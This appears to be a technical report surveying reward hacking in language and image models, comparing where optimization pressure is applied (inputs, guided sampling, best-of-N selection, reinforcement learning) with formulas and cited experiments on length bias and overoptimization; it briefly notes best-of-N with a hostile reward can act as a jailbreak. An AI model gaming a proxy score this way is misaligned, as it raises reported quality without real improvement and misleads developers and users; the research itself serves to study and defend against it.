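# Where optimization pressure is applied and how that shapes reward hacking

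## What is reward hacking, and where can optimization pressure be applied?

Reward hacking occurs when an optimizer raises a score by exploiting errors in it, while the quality the score should measure stays flat or falls. The problem is common in machine learning because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, such as helpful answers or good pictures, so they settle for something a computer can calculate. Often this is the output of a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) or the grade from an LLM judge (a second language model prompted to grade answers). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls such a signal "at best a proxy objective".

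The best-known cases of reward hacking come from training, which uses the score to adjust a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. But a developer can also optimize for the same score without changing the weights, by rewriting the model's instructions, steering it while it generates, or generating many outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. These methods differ widely in cost and in the lasting changes they make. It is less obvious whether they also differ in the hacking they produce.

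### How the models generate

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws the marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write as

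$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x).$$

Each token is drawn at random, so the same prompt yields different responses on different runs. Each token also depends on all the earlier ones, so a small change near the start can alter the rest of the response.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are usually diffusion models, and they learn by undoing damage. During training, engineers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in increasing amounts. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the recipe for step $t$:

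$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that late steps are nearly pure noise. A network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from the noisy image and a text description. Generation runs the other way. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) follows the prompt "a corgi in an astronaut suit" through Stable Diffusion: a text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the model starts from random noise. The network then estimates the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a picture emerges. (Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed space and converts the result to pixels at the end.)

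The sampler can add fresh randomness at each step or follow a fixed path, which is the solution of an ordinary differential equation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions. On the fixed path, the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the picture, so the noise is an input just as the prompt is.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward, meaning how well output $y$ does what the developer actually wants on input $x$, and let $\hat{R}(x,y)$ be the proxy reward, the imperfect score that the optimizer maximizes instead. Both belong to single outputs. To compare whole systems, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, averages them over inputs and over the outputs that a system $\pi$ produces:

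$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)].$$

Nobody can observe $R$ directly. Experimenters approximate it with expert review, separate tests, or another held-out evaluator (one the optimizer never used), and these can be wrong too.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one short and one long, each with a true reward of 0.6. The scorer favors length, so it gives the short answer a proxy reward of 0.6 and the long one 0.9. A model that picks the long answer 20% of the time has an expected proxy reward of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. If optimization raises that to 80% of the time, the expected proxy reward rises to 0.84, but the true reward stays at 0.6.

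Researchers disagree on whether a case like this counts as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all randomized policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, so almost any useful proxy is hackable in principle. The definition doesn't settle when hacking has actually happened.

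*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base model. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the base model's behaviour, and optimizing the proxy must drive true reward below the base model's level. In the paper's traffic simulator example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, but the correlation breaks once an optimizer maximizes speed. Without the correlation condition, maximizing the negative of the true reward would count as reward hacking.

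The second condition is too narrow for this report, because a score that rises while quality stays flat already misleads anyone who reads it. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt did this by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. In this report, reward hacking includes cases where the score rises and quality either stays flat or falls.

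### Measuring how far a model has moved

Comparing methods requires a common measure of how hard each one has pushed. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized output distribution $\pi$ and the base model's distribution $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the two-answer model, the move from 20% long to 80% long costs

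$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 1.11 - 0.28 = 0.83 \text{ nats}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the model doesn't change and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if it gives the long answer every time. For real text, no one can sum over all possible responses, so researchers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the optimized model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that it and the original model assign to them.

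KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the base model, but not in which direction. A model that always gave the short answer would be 0.22 nats from the base, and its proxy reward would be lower. KL divergence also depends on how much the model's behaviour changes, regardless of the size of the intervention. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change a model's outputs substantially while a long addition to the prompt can change them little, so counting edited words can't replace measuring the outputs.

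### The four pressure points

Optimization methods can be grouped by four pressure points, which are the parts of a system that optimization may change. This works better than Wahi's grouping, which is based on whether methods act on weights, on the selection of outputs, or on text. Steering a model partway through an output fits none of Wahi's categories well, and image generators have inputs other than text.

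| Pressure point | What changes | What stays fixed | Cost | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions, examples or starting noise | Weights and sampling rule | A search that generates and scores outputs for many candidate inputs | A prompt that serves later requests; optimized noise normally serves one image |
| Sampling process | Intermediate steps of a generation | Weights and input | Extra scoring during every generation | An unchanged generator, plus the scorer that steers it |
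| Choice among outputs | Which finished output the user receives | Weights, input and sampling rule | N generations and N scores per request | The chosen output |
| Weights | The model's parameters | The user's input and the sampling rule | A training run, then one ordinary generation per request | A new model, for every later user |

A scorer that scores long answers too highly can exert pressure at all four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Human raters often take length as a sign of thoroughness, so reward models trained on their ratings also favor longer answers.

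**Input.** The simplest way to raise the score from a scorer that favors long answers is to add an instruction to elaborate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such an instruction on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. A GPT-4 model compared with itself wins 50.0% of the time by construction. It won 64.3% of the time when told to answer "with as much detail as possible" and 22.9% when told to be concise. After a statistical correction for length, the same two instructions moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%, which suggests that most of the swing came from length alone, though some of the extra detail may have been useful. Dubois and colleagues wrote their instructions by hand, but prompt optimization automates this with a program that proposes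 new wordings, scores the outputs they produce, and keeps the wordings that score best.

Noise optimization belongs in the same category. It adjusts the starting noise of a frozen image generator until the finished picture scores higher. A scorer that overrates high contrast would create the same problem here as one that overrates length in text. Unlike an optimized prompt, the optimized noise is unreadable to people.

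**Sampling process.** Guidance uses the reward to alter the intermediate steps of generation. For language, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate scorer to predict a response's final reward while it is still unfinished. At each step, the system multiplies the base model's probability for a candidate token by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If longer answers earn more reward, a token that starts another paragraph becomes more likely and the end marker becomes less likely. A coarser version samples several candidate blocks of tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and continues from there.

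When Mudgal and colleagues used the coarser version with a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness, answers grew longer than the base model's, although the scorer was not meant to measure length. Adding a negative reward for length kept it steady but lowered the win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. Scorers that grade individual steps of mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness, which *CoLD* (2025) traces partly to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. In a diffusion model, guidance adds a steering term at each denoising step, again without retraining.

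**Choice among outputs.** Best-of-N sampling draws N complete outputs from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger N buys a higher expected reward with more generation, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) puts the trade. In the two-answer model, eight draws contain at least one long answer with probability $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$, and whenever a long answer appears the scorer selects it. Singhal and colleagues ran the crudest form of this on a question-answering dataset called WebGPT, simply keeping the longest of eight samples. Mean length rose from 100 tokens to 141. Simulated human judges preferred the longer answers to ordinary samples 48% of the time, so on that dataset the added length bought nothing. (On a set of technical questions the same trick won 57%.)

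**Weights.** Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, scores them, and updates the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Most recipes subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, here the base model, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

In its analysis, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\hat{R}/\beta}$ and rescales, so a small $\beta$ permits a large shift. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a learned reward model raised mean length from 100 tokens to 230, well above the longest of eight samples. Comparing rewards among answers of similar length, they attributed only 2% of the total gain to anything other than length. On the technical questions,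 about 53% of the gain came from other features. The problem persisted in later models. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a creative-writing model trained against a conventional reward model averaged a response length of 1,872, compared with 1,292 for a model trained with a more resistant method. Much of the extra length was self-justification appended to the writing.

Some newer reward models favor short answers over long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. A newer one from AllenAI picked it 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. Correcting for length can also cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a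 small Llama model, its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The length scorer is best read as an example of any score that gives a feature too much or too little weight.

### What the evidence has to settle

Training the two-answer model to the ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it give the long answer about 83% of the time, the same as best-of-8. The outputs, the true reward and the distance from the base model are therefore practically identical. The only differences are that training uses the developer's compute up front and changes the model's weights, while best-of-8 leaves the weights unchanged and needs extra compute from whoever runs the model on each query.

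Real systems have far more than two possible answers, so the methods may behave differently there. Prompt optimization can reach only behaviour that some prompt elicits. Best-of-N can return only what the base model produces within N tries, whereas training can make a response common even if the base model would have given it once in a billion tries. Whether these limits keep an optimizer away from a score's errors depends on where the errors lie, and some lie close to ordinary behaviour. True reward also often rises for a while before it falls, so a method that looks safe may only have stopped early. The length measurements above can't show whether the methods differ, because they come from different models, scorers and amounts of optimization. Experiments need to establish whether the choice of where to apply pressure changes how much hacking occurs, which kind occurs, or only how soon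 it occurs.

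## What happens when a reward picks the best of many samples?

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest of these methods to analyse, because the optimizer picks one of the responses the base model has already written. The outcome depends on how likely those responses are to include an exploit, and on how selecting an exploit affects true reward.

### How far selection moves the output

Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let $u$ be a response's percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1. An ordinary sample from the base model is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of N falls below $u$ only if all N samples do, which happens with probability $u^N$. Its percentile therefore has density $N u^{N-1}$ and an average of $N/(N+1)$. Averaging the logarithm of the density gives the KL divergence from the base model:

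$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. The integral assumes that no single response carries much probability. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, because the model almost never writes the same text twice, but for a question like "What is the capital of France?" it is already loose at around 20 samples.

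In another of their examples, which matters more for hacking, a model has five possible responses, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As N grows, the KL divergence first levels off near $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats, when the best of the four common responses is selected almost every time. Around N = 10,000 the rare response starts to appear, and the divergence rises again, towards 9.2 nats. If the rare response is an exploit, someone who saw the divergence level off at N = 100 might conclude that more samples would change little, when the hacking had yet to appear.

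Suppose one in a thousand of the base model's responses contains an exploit that makes the scorer rate it above every honest response. Best-of-N then returns one of these responses whenever at least one appears among the N samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$.

| N | Average percentile of the winner | KL bound (nats) | Chance that the exploit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.4% |
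| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 63.2% |

The chance passes one half at N = 693. A scorer that errs on one response in a thousand would do very well in an ordinary accuracy test, yet best-of-1,000 would return one of its errors on 63% of requests. If some honest responses outscore the trick, the figures in the last column are upper limits on how often the user receives the trick.

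### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how selection affects true reward over a wide range of N, and compared it with reinforcement learning. Human ratings for so many responses would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. They used this model's score, the gold reward, in place of true reward.

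Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

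Under both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With the base model's average reward set to zero and $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scorer's errors then lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. That curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data they already had.

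The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, reaching that second point takes a very large N. If the formula held that far, a curve that peaked at N = 1,000 would not return to the base model's level until N reached about 50 billion. On these curves, overoptimization at practical values of N therefore loses part of the gain and rarely all of it. Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires true reward to end below the base model's, would exclude most of that decline.

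Larger proxies trained on the same data gave higher peaks in gold reward, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons scored little better than chance, whatever their size. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter base model with one of 6 billion, the gold reward improved less because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger base model didn't speed up the hacking.

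**Comparison with reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and to pass the point where gold reward peaks. Much of the reason it looks slower and safer on this plot is the use of KL divergence as the measure. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes add to the divergence without raising the proxy or gold reward. Best-of-N wastes very little divergence. In Beirami and colleagues' worked examples, its win rate at a given divergence came close to the best any method could achieve.

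Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimization different methods have applied. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-N's gold reward, but its gold reward eventually reached a higher peak. This is evidence against a simple ranking in which selection is safe and training is not, although it comes from one setup. The matched-budget comparisons later in the report are a more direct test of that ranking.

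Gao and colleagues did most of their training runs without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not change the gold reward. The penalty made training settle closer to the base model, as stopping early would have done. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

On a single question, the process is more erratic than the averages show. Gao and colleagues list the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

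| N | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

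Selection picked the right answer at N = 10 but no longer picked it by N = 30. The last row shows a different problem, since the gold model rates the pothole above the sponge. The gold model can be wrong, so these experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one. They don't measure errors that both models share, or any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that gap as the main limitation of their design.

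**Why the gold reward falls.** Ordinary noise in the scorer cannot explain a peak. Suppose the proxy reward equals true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The expected true reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so more selection never lowers it. The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors become more common or larger towards the top of the ranking. Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. The preference for long answers can have this effect if a proxy keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

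### How much selection a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to better gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they found no clean law relating them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

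They derive it from an idealized model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Even a perfect scorer can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ by moving K nats away from a base model that ignores reward. The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction $p$ of responses is relevant to the prompt at hand, the optimizer can choose in an informed way among only about $2pM$ of them, and the best of $m$ normal draws beats the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. The tighter of the two limits applies:

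$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. In practice, K should grow in step with $\ln M$. A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks optimizing the proxy's errors. For best-of-N, where K is about $\ln N - 1$, the useful number of samples grows with the number of comparisons, at a rate between $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ according to the proof. The returns grow slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

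To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, for N up to 8,192, and recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

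A curve in plain $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fit the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin. The experiment thus strongly supports slow, logarithmic growth and supports the exact square-root form less strongly.

Aouad and colleagues got nearly the same fits with policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by an exponential of their proxy reward. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But it can't substitute for real training, because it uses only responses the base model wrote.

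The law also describes the peak but little of what lies beyond it. In the idealized model, the proxy makes perfect use of its data, so true reward levels off when the data run out. With real proxies, true reward can fall because they make confident mistakes. The experiments used the gold reward to find the best N, which a developer without access to true reward would have to guess.

### When true reward rises, falls or turns

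Whether more selection helps depends on what lies near the top of the proxy's ranking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at percentile $u$ of the ranking. The expected true reward of best-of-N is

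$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

This is a weighted average, and the weight shifts towards the top of the ranking as N grows. In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, $r(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. With the maximum scaled to 1, the formula gives an expected true reward of 0.19 for a single sample and 0.68 for N = 12 or 13. The expected reward then falls to 0.27 at N = 100 and 0.03 at N = 1,000. The best N puts most of the weight on the region where the scorer is still accurate.

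Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, $f(N)$ either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, but that claim is too strong. If $r(u)$ equals 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and again above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else, then $f$ rises to 0.61 at N = 3, drops to about 0.05 near N = 50, and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Gao and colleagues' riddle did not meet that condition, although their averages over many questions showed a single peak.

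**Softer selection.** If the top of the ranking is unreliable, one remedy is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat{R}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ this samples from the base model, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches standard best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its output distribution is very close to the ideal solution of the KL-penalized training objective, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats at equal expected proxy reward. A developer can therefore approximate a range of penalty strengths without training a model for each.

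Their algorithm HedgeTune sets the strength of selection. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and looks for the point where a little more selection would neither raise nor lower true reward. For best-of-N, that means solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-N, the equivalent condition is zero covariance between proxy percentile and true reward among the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. HedgeTune calibrates once, but it needs measurements of true reward from expert raters or a stronger scorer that is too expensive to run on every request. If the stronger scorer makes errors, HedgeTune will tune to them. Solving the equation finds only a turning point, which is the best setting only if the curve has a single peak.

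In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking of the highest-scoring ones. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than standard best-of-N once N reached about 50.

They also trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. When hacking appeared, tuning N or $\lambda$ against the larger model's scores recovered the peak. Some proxies disagreed with the larger model from the start, and their best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means no selection.

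**Competing tails.** Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how errors reach the top of the ranking in problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. With few samples the difference in means matters most, but with many the second term dominates, and the group with the wider spread produces the highest score.

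A scorer can therefore prefer correct answers on average and still select wrong ones at large N, if its scores for wrong answers vary more. This adds to Gao and colleagues' explanation, because no response needs to look unlike the training data. Noise that is larger for bad answers than for good ones is enough. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate N at which the wrong answers catch up:

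$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

$N^*$ is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means are one unit apart, $N^*$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 268,000 when they differ by 0.2.

The two accounts predict the same four patterns.

| As N grows, true reward or accuracy | Average true reward along the proxy ranking (Khalaf and colleagues) | Scores of correct answers compared with incorrect ones (Yano and colleagues) |
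|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Rises at the bottom and at the top | Higher mean, equal or wider spread |
| Rises, then falls | Rises at the bottom, falls at the top | Higher mean, narrower spread |
| Falls, then rises | Falls at the bottom, rises at the top | Lower mean, wider spread |
| Keeps falling | Falls at the bottom and at the top | Lower mean, equal or narrower spread |

Even in the first pattern, an imperfect scorer slows progress. With a perfect checker, best-of-N fails only if all N samples are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with N. With an imperfect scorer whose scores are normally distributed, the failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of N. If the scores of correct answers have 1.2 times the spread of those of incorrect answers, it shrinks roughly as N^-0.44, ignoring factors that change more slowly with N.

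Yano and colleagues checked the theory against 2,878 problem-model pairs from mathematics and programming benchmarks, with 10,000 responses for each pair. They scored the responses with six leading reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score about 89% of the time, but the scores of incorrect answers often had the wider spread. Under the theory, accuracy rises and then falls as N grows when both conditions hold. In the experiments, accuracy declined with larger N in some settings and kept improving or levelled off in others.

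They also propose a stopping rule that can be calibrated without knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. It stops sampling if the distribution with the lower mean is wider and the number of samples already exceeds the estimated $N^*$. With the reward model whose scores produced the most hacking, the rule raised accuracy on the affected problems and reduced the number of samples needed. On problems where accuracy was still rising, it did not improve accuracy.

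Unlike HedgeTune, the rule does not need true rewards, but it assumes that the higher-scoring group of answers is the correct one. Hacking can break this assumption. If most wrong answers share a feature that the scorer overrates, the wrong group scores higher. Small errors in the estimated spreads can also change $N^*$ by orders of magnitude.

### What selection finds and what it can't reach

Best-of-N is an efficient way to find rare errors in a scorer. If the base model produces an exploit with probability $q$, about $1/q$ samples will usually include one, and the scorer will select it. A developer can use this to check a scorer before training against it, by running a large N on test prompts and reading the winning samples. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-N with a hostile reward also works as a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to produce what its safety training should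 prevent.

The same arithmetic limits how often best-of-N can return a rare exploit. If the base model produces a response with probability $q$, best-of-N returns it with probability at most $Nq$. At N = 1,000, a once-in-a-billion exploit reaches the user at most once in a million requests, and an exploit that the base model never produces never reaches the user.

Best-of-N is especially unlikely to find exploits that need several rare steps. An exploit that depends on five independent choices, each with a 1% chance, appears on average once in ten billion samples. Best-of-N scores only finished responses and starts again from the same base model on every request, so a response that gets four of the five steps right doesn't make the fifth any more likely in later samples.

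## What happens when a reward steers generation step by step?

Methods that score unfinished outputs can reach exploits that best-of-N almost never finds. Take the exploit that depends on five choices with a 1% chance each, and suppose the score rises after every right choice. A search that draws 300 candidates for each choice and keeps the highest-scoring one gets all five right with probability $(1-0.99^{300})^5 \approx 0.78$. It needs 1,500 short continuations, whereas best-of-N needs about ten billion complete samples. Developers use these methods because the reduction is just as large when the five choices are the steps of a correct proof.

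### The reward-tilted target

Most step-by-step methods aim at the same distribution over finished outputs, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat{R}(y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is the ideal solution of KL-penalized training again, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much extra reward an output needs to make up for being unlikely under the base model. If the base model produces one output a thousand times less often than another, the rarer output needs $\alpha \ln 1000 \approx 6.9\alpha$ more reward to become equally likely.

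Even a perfect sampler would hack the proxy if $\alpha$ were small enough, because the target contains the proxy's errors. Steering adds errors of its own, since it has to judge outputs before they are finished. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the exact rule for text:

$$\pi^*(y_k \mid y_{<k}) \propto \pi_0(y_k \mid y_{<k})\; W(y_{\le k}), \qquad W(y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{\hat{R}(y)/\alpha} \,\middle|\, y_{\le k}\right].$$

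The value $W$ is the average of $e^{\hat{R}/\alpha}$ over the base model's possible completions of the text. With the true $W$, sampling one token at a time would match the target distribution exactly. Computing $W$ exactly is usually infeasible, so developers estimate it with a trained scorer, as Mudgal and colleagues do, or use a rougher measure of progress.

### Guided decoding and beam search in language models

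Small errors in the estimated value can add up over a long output. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the reward is 1 for any string without a c. Strings from the correct target therefore have equal numbers of a's and b's on average. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. The sampler then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters would have about 5,240 a's, which would almost never happen under the correct target. The reward doesn't fall, because every string still avoids c. But if the letter a stood for a stock phrase, the output would overuse it, even though no single step looked badly wrong.

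Errors can also make steering too weak. In another example, the value estimate is correct but arrives one token late, so it can't help choose the current token and the sampler behaves exactly like the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler that sometimes erases tokens and tries again, so later information can correct earlier choices. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, its accuracy doesn't get worse as the output gets longer. They also show that errors don't build up if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. The build-up comes from inconsistent step scores, which are a separate problem from a wrong final reward.

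**Beam search** keeps several partial solutions at once. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues applied it to whole reasoning steps. With a beam width of $k$, the model proposes $k$ next steps for each of $k$ partial solutions, and the search keeps the $k$ highest-scoring of the $k^2$ candidates. The researchers tested widths up to 4 on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Their two scorers were perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, and a network trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct.

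| Model | Accuracy without search | Change at width 4, perplexity | Change at width 4, trained step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | About 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The same search with the same models thus helped or hurt depending on the scorer. Dalal and colleagues explain this with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates,

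$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

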